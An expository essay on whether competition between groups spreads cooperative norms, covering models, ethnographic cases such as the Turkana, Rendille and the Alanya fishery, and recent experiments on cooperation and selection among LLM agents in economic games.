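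War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. In this example the stronger group wins 60% of wars, and the rest are draws. When it wins, it kills half of the other group's survivors, and its own offspring fill the vacant places. With a larger difference in strength, the winners would kill a larger share.

After any war, the members of each group play a contribution game. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share. People then have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of each group moves elsewhere. Choi and Bowles repeated the cycle for 50,000 generations.

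In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists and about 15% were parochial. Only 4% were both, and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% had each trait, two-thirds were parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. War in this state killed 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles took from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

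Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices to help their group but do not win it any land. Parochial non-altruists give up the gains from peaceful contact with outsiders and do not fight. Parochial altruists make both sacrifices and also risk death, but their groups defeat and replace groups with fewer parochial altruists. The model has no punishment or reward to compensate them. A parochial altruist would on average leave more children by switching to another type, even allowing for the greater risk that the group would lose a war.

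The model partly assumes the connection it sets out to explain, because only people hostile to outsiders fight in it. A tolerant altruist does not defend even his own group. If he did, a group could be safe without being hostile, and hostility would be less useful. The result shows that generosity and hostility can support each other under these rules, but not that one requires the other.

Choi and Bowles wrote about genes but stated that they had no evidence that genes for these traits exist. They also noted that teaching can redirect or override people's parochialism. According to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025), most scholars now find the genetic version implausible. A cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, is still possible.

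To test the model's assumptions, Böhm and colleagues measured how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and separately between a member of their own group and an outsider. Among German students and football fans, people who were more generous to their own group also tended to be fairer to outsiders, with correlations of roughly 0.5. Across all five studies, 43% of the measurements showed someone who was generous and treated both groups equally, while 14% showed someone generous who mildly favoured their own group. The most common type was therefore closest to the tolerant altruist, who does poorly in both of the model's stable states.

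But generosity can contribute to conflict. Böhm and colleagues let fans of two rival clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, give up money to help their own side and harm the other. Fans who were more generous or more parochial gave more. The researchers also found that people were more parochial toward some outside groups than others, which a model with a single trait for hostility cannot represent.

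### When fairness to outsiders pays

In the Kenyan study, the Borana endorsed cooperation more than the other three peoples did, especially with strangers from a different people. Handley and Mathew attribute this to Islam, which encourages more general giving among the Borana they interviewed. They suggest that selection may also act between religious groups, which would fit the link between belief in a watchful god and fairness to distant co-religionists. But the vignettes identified strangers by their people rather than their religion, so Borana generosity was not explicitly limited to fellow Muslims.

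The Rendille more often approved of cooperating with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they are culturally closer to other Rendille. Kenya has about 60,000 Rendille and 250,000 Samburu, and the Rendille depend on good relations with their stronger neighbours. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have shaped the norm through deliberation. If so, a group can work out whom it is dangerous to offend without selection first eliminating groups that get it wrong.

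Trade can have a similar effect. Beheim and Bell argue that where groups exchange goods, or can help each other through a local disaster, selection may favour generosity to outsiders and skill in dealing with other cultures. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, cite Jha's finding that towns that had been medieval trading ports were more ethnically mixed than others but five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950. Jha's explanation is that both communities profited from trade and developed lasting institutions to protect it. That period came centuries after the medieval trade, so such norms may outlast the conditions that produced them.

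Ross and Pisor studied two Colombian communities where Afrocolombian and Indigenous Emberá people live together. Favouritism toward people's own group varied considerably between the communities. Where it occurred, it seemed to depend on which group people thought was in greater economic need rather than on group identity itself. This is evidence against the idea that people everywhere automatically favour their own group, though two communities are too few to show how common either pattern is.

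### Three kinds of constraint

A constraint is a value that forbids certain acts, such as lying or harming the innocent, even when those acts would serve a person's goals. The evidence for constraints differs greatly depending on whom they protect: group members, partners who can retaliate or leave, or outsiders who can do neither.

The evidence is strongest for norms that restrict how people treat members of their own group. The Turkana norm against raiding other Turkana protects about a million people, most of whom will never meet, and it applies at the scale where cultural differences between groups are large. Selection between groups predicts this pattern, although no study has tracked the norm as it spread from one people to another.

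The Rendille and the trading ports are also good evidence that people restrain themselves toward partners who can retaliate or leave. It is less clear that selection between groups causes this restraint, since both sides can see what they would lose. In the table of livestock norms, restraint toward everyone wins only because harming outsiders leads to a loss of 5 units. If that loss fell below 3, because the partner became too weak to take revenge or had nothing left to trade, the norm that protects only members would win again, though habits and institutions might delay the change.

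None of this evidence shows that selection between groups favours constraints on how members treat outsiders who can neither retaliate nor leave. In Choi and Bowles's model, victors kill and replace a larger share of their victims when the victims are weaker. History includes similar cases, such as the genocide of Native Americans in California from the 1840s to the 1870s, which Ross and Pisor mention. Such cases show that a group can destroy a much weaker one without ending up worse off, though they do not prove that cruelty spread because it succeeded.

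People sometimes protect powerless outsiders. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised more than 27,000 people who risked their lives to save Jews. In the Kenyan study, approval of cooperation was highest, and fell least with cultural distance, when the stranger was a hungry woman who needed relief food or an injured man on his way to hospital. Handley and Mathew suggest that these stories arouse the most empathy, or that people have learned national norms about services the state provides. If empathy explains the result, concern for others extends beyond the group without any advantage to the group. If national norms explain it, the stranger is protected as a fellow citizen, so the norm still protects members, but of a larger group.

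## Whether self-interest explains the same norms without selection between groups

If the Rendille elders worked out for themselves that offending the Samburu was dangerous, their norm could have arisen without selection between groups. People may create many other norms the same way. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues argued in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016) that no existing alternative was clearly a complete explanation of cooperation that rests on learned rules. Their critics think self-interest, or instincts inherited from small societies, can explain most of it.

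### Rules made by interested parties

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, propose that people try to enforce whatever behaviour benefits them, and that a group's rules reflect who is best able to do so. People with property enforce a rule against theft because they don't want anyone to steal from them. In Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model, by contrast, people punish to escape punishment themselves, so they will enforce any rule. Boyd and Richerson also assume that everyone can punish equally easily, whereas chiefs, elders and parents can usually punish more easily than others.

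If self-interest shapes norms, people with roughly equal power should agree on rules that benefit most of them. When power is unequal, the rules should favour the powerful, unless the powerful also gain from the group's success. Singh and colleagues compare merchant ships with pirate ships. Merchant ship owners hired a captain who could legally use force, and the rules on board were autocratic. Pirates owned their ships jointly, their captains had no legal backing for violence, and they had more democratic rules and shared the proceeds. Similarly, in a comparison of 19 Polynesian societies, those whose rulers could use more force against their own people had rules that gave more food to chiefs and took property rights away from commoners.

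If self-interest explains rules, they should also change when the balance of power changes. Among the Enga of New Guinea, young men acquired shotguns and M16 rifles in the 1990s, and the rules that had limited warfare broke down. Enga leaders have since begun to restore order.

Most of these cases are illustrations that Singh and colleagues picked, so they show that self-interest can shape rules but not how often it does. Defenders of cultural group selection, including Maciej Chudek, Wanying Zhao and Joseph Henrich in 2013, also doubt that people can foresee what a complicated rule will do. Singh and colleagues reply with cases such as one in which a man took a horse without asking. In response, Cheyenne chiefs banned borrowing horses without permission and announced that anyone who tried to keep one would be whipped. The chiefs evidently understood what their rule would do, but its effects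 were much easier to predict than those of a new marriage system or tax.

Explaining where a rule came from does not explain why it spread, and Singh and colleagues accept that rules often spread through selection between groups. Shang Yang's reforms in the Chinese state of Qin weakened the slave-owning aristocracy and helped a rising class of landlords. The reforms also let Qin mobilise far more of its resources, and the state went on to conquer its neighbours and found the first unified Chinese empire.

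Self-interest can also stop a good rule from spreading. Suppose a ruler takes 40% of an economy that produces 100 units. Railways would raise output to 120 but weaken his control, so that he could take only 30%. He would then get 36 units instead of 40, so he keeps the railways out. Singh and colleagues cite the argument that Tsar Nicholas I of Russia blocked railways and factories because he feared that peasants who gathered in cities would organise against him. In such cases a group may keep a harmful rule until a rival defeats the group or power shifts within it.

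### The Alanya fishery

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a reform that involved no rival groups in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers worked the waters off Alanya in Turkey. They fought over the best places to set their nets, sometimes violently, and the competition made fishing more expensive and less predictable. Members of the local fishing cooperative then spent about ten years trying different rules.

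Under the system they settled on, each September the fishers listed everyone entitled to fish. They also listed the fishing sites, spacing them so that a net at one site would not block the fish heading for the next. Each boat drew lots for its starting site, then moved one site east every day until January and one site west every day until May. The fish migrate along the coast, so this rotation gave every boat a fair chance at the best catches.

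Suppose ten boats share ten sites, one of which yields 100 kilos of fish a day while the others yield 20 each. If the boats rotate, each averages 28 kilos a day without having to fight for it. The rule needs no paid guards. The crew whose turn it is at the best site will arrive early and notice an intruder at once, and it stands to lose 80 kilos by giving way. Other crews have reason to support that crew because they will want the same right on their own turn. The fishers handled violations in the coffee house, through social pressure and occasionally threats of violence.

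The fishers at Alanya escaped a bad situation in a decade, although no rival fishery threatened them or gave them a model to copy. Their case is evidence against the idea that groups usually stay stuck with bad rules until a better group replaces or influences them.

Defenders of cultural group selection can answer that Alanya's fishers already had a cooperative, and that national law gave such cooperatives authority over local arrangements. Earlier competition between groups may have helped to spread institutions of that kind. Ostrom also described two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where larger and more divided groups of fishers failed to solve similar problems. If fishers elsewhere copied Alanya because it was doing better, that would be cultural group selection. Alanya's success shows that groups can reform themselves, but a single case cannot establish how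 often they manage it.

### Bargaining over how much to punish

Powers and Lehmann (2013), in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, modelled people who negotiate their own rules. Each person can stay out of a joint project, such as an irrigation system, join and contribute, or join and free-ride. Joining lowers a person's potential number of offspring by 0.1, because negotiating takes time and effort. Contributing lowers it by another 0.1 and adds 0.9 to a common fund. The members decide together how much of the fund to spend on sanctions against free-riders, and the rest increases the number of people the land can support.

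If the members spend 15% of the fund on sanctions, each contributor pays for 0.135 units of punishment, divided among the free-riders. A free-rider then loses more than the 0.1 he saves if contributors make up more than about 43% of members. If the members spend only 5%, contributors must make up more than 69%. Nobody gains by leaving punishment to others, because the common fund pays for it.

Real institutions can reward enforcement in a similar way. In Spain's huerta irrigation systems, farmers often chose monitors from among themselves, and the monitors kept a third of the fine from anyone they caught.

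In a single mixed population, however, the project did not last. Everyone in it benefits equally from a well-chosen level of sanctions, so a person who prefers the right level has no more children than anyone else. Preferences drifted at random until members spent too little on sanctions. Free-riders then took over, and people who stayed out of the project later replaced them.

When Powers and Lehmann divided the population into 50 groups, cooperation lasted. Groups settled on spending about 10% to 20% of the fund on sanctions. They grew from 20 people to about 200, or to 1,000 in a version that left more room for growth. Groups with better rules grew larger and sent out more migrants, who took their preferences with them.

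Powers and Lehmann stress that their model involves no war and doesn't require any group to split or die out. But the better rules spread because the groups that hold them grow faster, which is cultural group selection in its broad sense. The model supports the critics' view that people can organise punishment so that it benefits the punishers, but it also supports the defenders' view that good rules need competition between groups to spread. The second result depends on the assumption that people inherit their preferences from their parents and never work out which level of sanctions would be best.

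Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016), in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, argue that real people can work out such norms by negotiating. They distinguish a political stage, in which people negotiate rules, from an economic stage, in which people live under them. They think research on cultural evolution has largely ignored the political stage and so has wrongly concluded that rules change only through slow competition between groups.

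However, negotiation becomes harder as groups grow. In *Playing the political game*, Powers, Perret and Currie (2023) modelled this and found that the growing difficulty of reaching a consensus favours a change from egalitarian to hierarchical organisation. Leaders can then write rules for their own benefit. Bargaining among equals therefore explains fair rules better in a fishing village than in a state of millions.

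### Instincts from small societies

People may also treat strangers well because of instincts that evolved when humans rarely met strangers. According to the misfiring hypothesis, natural selection shaped human social instincts in small foraging societies, where people mostly helped relatives or others they would meet again. In a city, the same instincts lead a traveller to tip a waiter she will never see again. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, call this view the "Pleistocene adapted mind". In this view, the mind consists of specialised procedures for tasks such as detecting cheats, which respond to any situation that resembles the ones they evolved to handle.

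Helping a stranger can make sense even if a second meeting is unlikely. Suppose helping uses 1 unit of resources and starts a friendship worth 20 units if the two people meet again. Helping is worthwhile on average if the chance of meeting again is more than 5%. A person who is 90% sure she will never see the stranger again should therefore still help, although she will usually get nothing back. In simulations by Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow and colleagues (2011), agents evolved to cooperate even when they believed they would probably meet only once, because missing a lasting partnership lost them more than helping someone they never met again.

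The evidence from real behaviour is mixed. Max Ernest-Jones, Daniel Nettle and Melissa Bateson (2011) found that people in a university cafeteria were about half as likely to leave litter when posters showed eyes instead of flowers. The posters did not make anyone more likely to be reported, so the result suggests that people respond automatically to signs of being watched. But two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) found that such pictures did not make people more generous.

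Ernst Fehr and Henrich objected in 2003 that people readily distinguish single encounters from repeated ones, and cooperate more in the repeated ones. Matthew Zefferman (2014) criticised the simulations for assuming that cooperation is the best response to a lasting relationship. Many behaviours can be stable when people meet repeatedly, so he argued that learning the local norm would do better than cooperating automatically. Richerson and colleagues add that foragers probably already dealt with many people outside their families under shared norms, in societies of several hundred to several thousand.

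The link Henrich and colleagues found between buying food and making larger offers is also hard to reconcile with misfiring. If fairness to strangers were left over from life in small societies, people who still live in them should show it at least as strongly as anyone else. Misfiring may explain why a traveller feels an urge to tip, but not why societies differ so much or why some built courts and tax offices.

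Another, simpler explanation for some kindness to strangers is that it still benefits the person being kind. Powers and his co-authors point out that strangers can learn how a person has behaved in the past from credit agencies and online ratings, much as foragers do from gossip.

### Do groups copy themselves?

Some critics think the idea of cultural group selection is confused, whatever the evidence. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that natural selection requires things that copy themselves, with random errors, over many generations. A successful society usually becomes larger, richer or more powerful, but it does not produce copies of itself. New norms aren't random errors either, since leaders and reformers design them to solve problems. Pinker also noted that men in tribal wars tend to avoid deadly risks unless others shame or punish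 them.

His point about warriors is a good argument against blind self-sacrifice, but it is consistent with the punishment account, as the Turkana show. His argument about copying is weaker, because a norm can spread when people copy prosperous groups, even if no group produces offspring.

Pinker's point about design matters more. If reformers always chose well, selection between groups would not be needed to explain which norms spread. But if ten states each tried a carefully designed reform and only two of the reforms worked, selection between the states would still determine which reforms survived. The importance of group selection therefore depends on how often reformers succeed, which is an empirical question rather than a matter of definition.

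Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner (2011), in *Sixteen Common Misconceptions about the Evolution of Cooperation in Humans*, objected that researchers confuse how a behaviour works with why it evolved. If someone shares food because she learned a norm, the norm explains how she came to share, but not why natural selection produced people who learn such norms. They also objected to calling an act altruistic just because it leaves a person worse off in a single game, when it may benefit that person over a lifetime.

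Defenders of cultural group selection reply that learned behaviour can change what natural selection favours. Dairy farming, a cultural practice, gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk. Their claim is also mainly about which norms spread, not about who has more children. West and his co-authors therefore have a strong case against claims that humans evolved to be altruists, but a weaker one against the claim that competition between groups spreads norms.

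Another critic, Neal, argues that Boyd and Richerson presuppose the cooperation they set out to explain. This is at least partly true of their examples. In the story of the lakeside village, the fishermen have a cooperative before anyone copies them, and punishment in the 1992 model works only once nearly everyone takes part. Defenders can say that the theory explains how cooperation spreads, but someone has to start it, and Alanya is a documented case of people doing so by negotiation. The self-interest account is therefore strongest in explaining how cooperation starts, which cultural group selection explains least well.

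### Similar morals in 60 cultures

Some moral judgements are similar across many cultures, although groups might be expected to hold very different rules if punishment can hold almost any rule in place. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic writings on 60 cultures for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 judgements they found, people considered the behaviour good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed that he was not afraid of others.

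The result counts against the idea that societies adopt moral rules at random. If people make rules in their own interest, similar rules should appear wherever people face similar problems. Hardly anyone, for example, wants neighbours who steal. The misfiring hypothesis also predicts similar rules, because people everywhere share the same instincts.

Cultural group selection can also explain the similarity if groups that despised bravery or generosity have already disappeared, but this is hard to test because the evidence would have to come from those groups. The study also looked only for seven behaviours that counted as cooperative under its theory, and not at food taboos or funeral customs, which may vary much more. Societies that agree bravery is good may still disagree about whom a brave man may attack.

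Newly adopted norms would provide a better test. If groups arrive at norms by chance and competition then removes the bad ones, many new norms should be useless or harmful, whereas norms designed by people serving their own interests should benefit somebody from the start.

### Speed, rivals and harmful norms

| | Selection between groups | Rules made by interested parties | Misfiring instincts |
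|---|---|---|---|
| How fast norms change | Over centuries by conquest, or within a generation by copying | Within years, if interests or power change | Slowly, since instincts change over many generations |
| Whether good norms need rival groups to spread | Yes | No | No |
| Which harmful norms last | Any that punishment or habit can hold in place, even if they benefit nobody | Mainly those that benefit the powerful | Those that appeal to instincts unsuited to modern life |

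Records of norms as they changed would be the clearest evidence, but few exist. Besides Alanya, Ostrom described water users near Los Angeles who were draining the groundwater they shared. They negotiated limits on pumping without pressure from any rival group, and neighbouring districts later borrowed and adapted their institutions. Bargaining explains the first agreement, but the later borrowing looks like selection between groups.

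Foot-binding, a norm that crippled girls' feet, lasted for centuries in China because a girl with unbound feet would have trouble finding a husband, so no family could safely stop alone. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) cites figures showing that in Dingxian, a rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to zero by 1919. Reformers had persuaded families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

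Foot-binding lasted a long time and ended suddenly, which fits the theories that a group can get stuck with a bad norm and that its members can escape it by agreement. Men may have benefited from the practice, though, by gaining some control over women. The reformers also told families that people in other countries did not bind feet, so comparison with other groups played a part in ending it.

Comparisons of many societies give mixed evidence. Sarah Mathew and Charles Perreault (2015) compared 172 Native American societies and found that cultural history explained more of their behaviour than the environment did, which suggests that many customs last a long time. But Erik Ringen, Pavel Duda and Adrian Jaeggi (2019) found that food sharing was only weakly related to cultural ancestry. Norms that matter to people every day may adapt quickly to local conditions, which would leave less for selection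 between groups to explain.

Singh has since contributed to a review that is more cautious about people's ability to improve their rules. In *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?*, Molho, Peña and colleagues (2024) argue that norms and institutions improve more slowly than tools. One person can try a new fish hook, but a group has to agree before it can try a new rule. A rule's effects also take longer to appear, and people with different interests may disagree about whether it has worked. In one large experiment they cite, players who could set the penalties for departing from an established norm tended to set them too high, which hindered changes that would have benefited the players.

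Alanya may have succeeded because a fisher could tell within a season whether a rule had reduced the fighting, so trial and error could work. People cannot easily judge a rule whose effects take decades to appear. Selection between groups is likely to matter most for these rules, because it can favour a good rule even when nobody understands why it works.

Some researchers now make much larger claims for selection between groups. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution*, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood (2025) argue that culture is replacing genes as the main influence on how people's lives turn out. Because much of this culture, such as medicine and law, depends on organised groups, they think humans may be in the early stages of an evolutionary transition from individuals to groups, like the one from single cells to animals. But people could come to depend heavily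 on their group's institutions even if members designed most of those institutions themselves, so growing dependence on culture does not by itself show that selection between groups is driving the change.

Molho and colleagues suggest using a method from research on tools to test how rules improve. In one such experiment, each participant adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster, then passed the design and an explanation of it to the next. The wheels improved, although the participants' understanding of them did not. Groups could pass on rules for sharing a resource in the same way. To separate the rival theories, some groups would see only the rules of the group before them, while others would see several earlier groups' rules and earnings. If the rules improved equally in both cases, bargaining within groups would be enough to explain the improvement. If they improved only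 when people could copy the most successful group, the improvement would be due mostly to selection between groups.

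## Experiments on selection and group competition among AI agents

Researchers can run the same society of AI agents many times, which they cannot do with the Turkana or the Genoese, and can read every strategy the agents use. The agents in these experiments are large language models (LLMs) such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. Researchers describe a game to the model in a written instruction, called a prompt, and the model responds with its move. Agents usually inherit text, such as a strategy or an instruction, though in some experiments they inherit the choice of model.

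### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each and had them play 12 rounds in pairs. In each pair, a donor decided how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. The donor saw how the recipient had behaved before. Former partners never met again, so an agent could gain from giving only through its reputation. After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them for the next game. The experiment lasted ten generations.

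Each society consisted of copies of one model. Cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, Claude's scores rose further but the other models' did not. Claude's strategies became more elaborate over time and began to depend on how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others.

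These models are now two years old, but the experiment still raises the question of how generosity among Claude agents survived selection. Agents survived by being richer than other members of their own society. A donor who gave up 5 units made a rival 10 units richer, so selection should have removed generous agents unless others refused to give to misers. Claude's strategies may have punished misers enough to prevent this. Alternatively, Claude may have tended to write more generous strategies than the ones it read, regardless of which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes noted that their design could not rule out this second explanation.

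Runs with the same model also ended differently. Selection between groups needs such differences, but each society developed alone and could not replace or influence another.

### Teams with a rival

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested a theory that people cooperate most when they meet repeatedly and their group also faces a rival. Six agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got nothing. The prompt called the choices "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting which was better.

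Tonini and Galke ran three versions of the experiment, each five times with each of three small models. In one version, all six agents played each other as individuals. In another, they formed two teams of three and played only against the rival team. In the third, they formed the same size teams but played against both rivals and teammates.

| Model and moves counted | Cooperation without teams | Cooperation when only rivals met | Cooperation when teammates and rivals met |
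|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all moves | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3, first moves | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi 4, all moves | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi 4, first moves | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito, all moves | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito, first moves | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi 4 cooperated most in the last version, mainly with teammates. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it answered questions about the game least accurately.

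The prompts and the scoring can explain much of the increase. Agents in the last version were instructed to aim for the highest group score as well as the highest personal score. Two teammates earn 6 points for their team if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so an agent can always raise its team's score by cooperating with a teammate. Teammates played each other in 6 of the 15 matches in the last version and in none of the matches in the version where only rivals met.

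The higher cooperation on first moves is more interesting, because agents did not yet know which team their opponent belonged to. But two of each agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so an agent trying to help its team had some reason to begin by cooperating. The confidence intervals for first-move cooperation also overlapped slightly with those in the version without teams.

The agents in this experiment inherited nothing, and no team grew or disappeared. Like the students who competed in Paris and Valencia, they responded to a rival and a goal that the experimenters gave them. The result shows that such instructions can increase cooperation within a team, but the experiment did not test whether selection between groups spreads cooperation.

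### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 people who use AI assistants and copy the choices of more successful users. Each user has a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and gives it either a Collective instruction, with a word such as "altruistic", or a Selfish one, with a word such as "opportunistic". For each game, the researchers had every model write 512 strategies under each instruction and turn them into code.

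In each generation, users played 20-round games in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other user had earned more. A few users also changed their model or instruction at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run.

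In the public goods game, the program doubles contributions and divides them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, agents harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

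| Game | Users with the Collective instruction, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users with the Collective instruction, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

As groups get larger, contributors get back less of what they contribute, and randomly formed groups differ less from one another. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 1 unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. If half of all users give the Collective instruction, 1 in 16 groups of 4 will consist entirely of such users, whereas a group of 64 will almost always have between 20 and 44 of them.

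Agents that always contributed should still lose out in groups of 4. Random groups of that size have an average FST of 0.25, whereas contributing needs an FST above 0.5 to spread when contributions double in value. But many of the Collective strategies were conditional. Claude's and GPT's were typically close to a rule of contributing if at least one other member had done so in the previous round. An agent that starts by contributing and then follows this rule loses only half a unit among three free-riders, because it stops after the first round. In a group of four such agents, each earns 40 units over the game, compared with 20 in a group of free-riders.

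Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably kept the Collective instruction common in small groups. Random changes alone would keep each instruction at about 50%, so shares of 40% and 56% show that selection did not eliminate the Collective instruction, but they are weak evidence that selection favoured it. In the common-pool game, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two instructions. Both kinds of Gemini strategy preserved the resource well in groups of 4, so neither had much selective advantage over the other.

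The groups were also temporary: users joined new random groups each time, so no group could pass on its norms. Larger groups also make cooperation harder to sustain in Traulsen and Nowak's model, but there successful groups last long enough to grow and split. The exact shares also depended on how strongly users responded to earnings, although larger groups carried a greater risk of poor results throughout. Flint et al. (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that group size can matter without selection too, when interaction between models magnifies or reverses their individual biases.

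### One table or many

Population size can have the opposite effect from group size. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a six-player collective-risk game. Each player has 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fall short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's remaining money. The researchers measured what five models earned in groups made up of one model or two. They then calculated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more.

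When the whole population was a single group of six, selection most favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to the other members of its group. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected in this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed randomly between groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share of 20 units.

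Qwen3 often contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If it does this in a group with five fair-share players, the total is 118, just below the target, and at a 90% risk Qwen3 can expect to keep 2.2 units while the others can expect 2. Qwen3 would have kept 20 units if it had made its last contribution, but it still does better than the rest of its group. If there is only one group, other agents will tend to copy it. In a larger population, some fair-share players are in groups without Qwen3 and keep 20 units each, which raises the average payoff from fair sharing.

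This is the conflict between success within groups and success in competition between groups, with payoffs from models that companies have released. But the spread from agent to agent is calculated, and the winner changes if selection is weak or one of the competing models is absent. At low risk, Qwen3 won in both populations.

### A market with and without selection

The donor game did not show whether selection or rewriting had changed the agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) separated the two by adding a condition without selection. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

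One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word) and did not penalise mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by revising that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned how the market worked or how well they were doing, so they could not plan to exploit its rules.

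The control condition had no payments. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with agents whose prompts were Claude's rewrites of randomly chosen members' prompts. Any consistent change in this condition must come from the rewriting. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
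|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market, but it also rose by 29 points in the control, which had no selection, so selection may not account for the whole 57-point rise. The rise in the control was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but rewriting may also tend to produce more careful prompts. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than without selection, so selection itself had an effect. The difference in answer length between these two conditions was not significant.

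The control results are clearer for the market that charged for tokens, where answers became shorter and less accurate. Rewriting alone had neither effect, so it cannot explain the change. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents whose prompts discouraged writing survived longer, and the prompts came to include instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". Claude calculates more accurately when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also made them less accurate. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from the same founder.

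This experiment concerns selection among individual agents, which did not help one another and were not divided into groups. It shows that a market can remove a valuable trait without penalising it, if the trait is linked to something the market does penalise. In this market, customers paid the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, so accuracy cost the agent money and benefited only the customer.

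### Selecting whole groups

One recent experiment tests selection between groups more directly. According to Huynh and colleagues, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts collapsed into defection when they evolved under individual selection, but stayed prosocial under group selection. Cultural group selection predicts this result. How far it applies outside the laboratory depends on whether groups there would replace one another as they did in the experiment, and on how different those groups remained.

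Groups can also spread their norms by attracting members. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. When one group was richer, agents in the poorer group did not move to it on their own, even though moving was free. Many agents running on weaker models did move if the richer group first invited them. In Gürerk's experiment, by contrast, people moved in large numbers once they saw that the group with sanctions earned more. If AI agents do not look for better groups, migration will spread successful norms only when someone recruits or reassigns the agents.

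*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models group selection among people who choose how to use AI, and the AI itself has no norms. Some people ask AI for suggestions and do most of the creative work themselves, while others let AI do most of it. Zhong and colleagues assume that the second approach improves average results more but makes people's work more alike. Exceptional work then becomes rarer, so the next generation has less to build on. In one comparison, people who let AI do most of the work got better results at first, but those who used it for suggestions overtook them after 18 generations.

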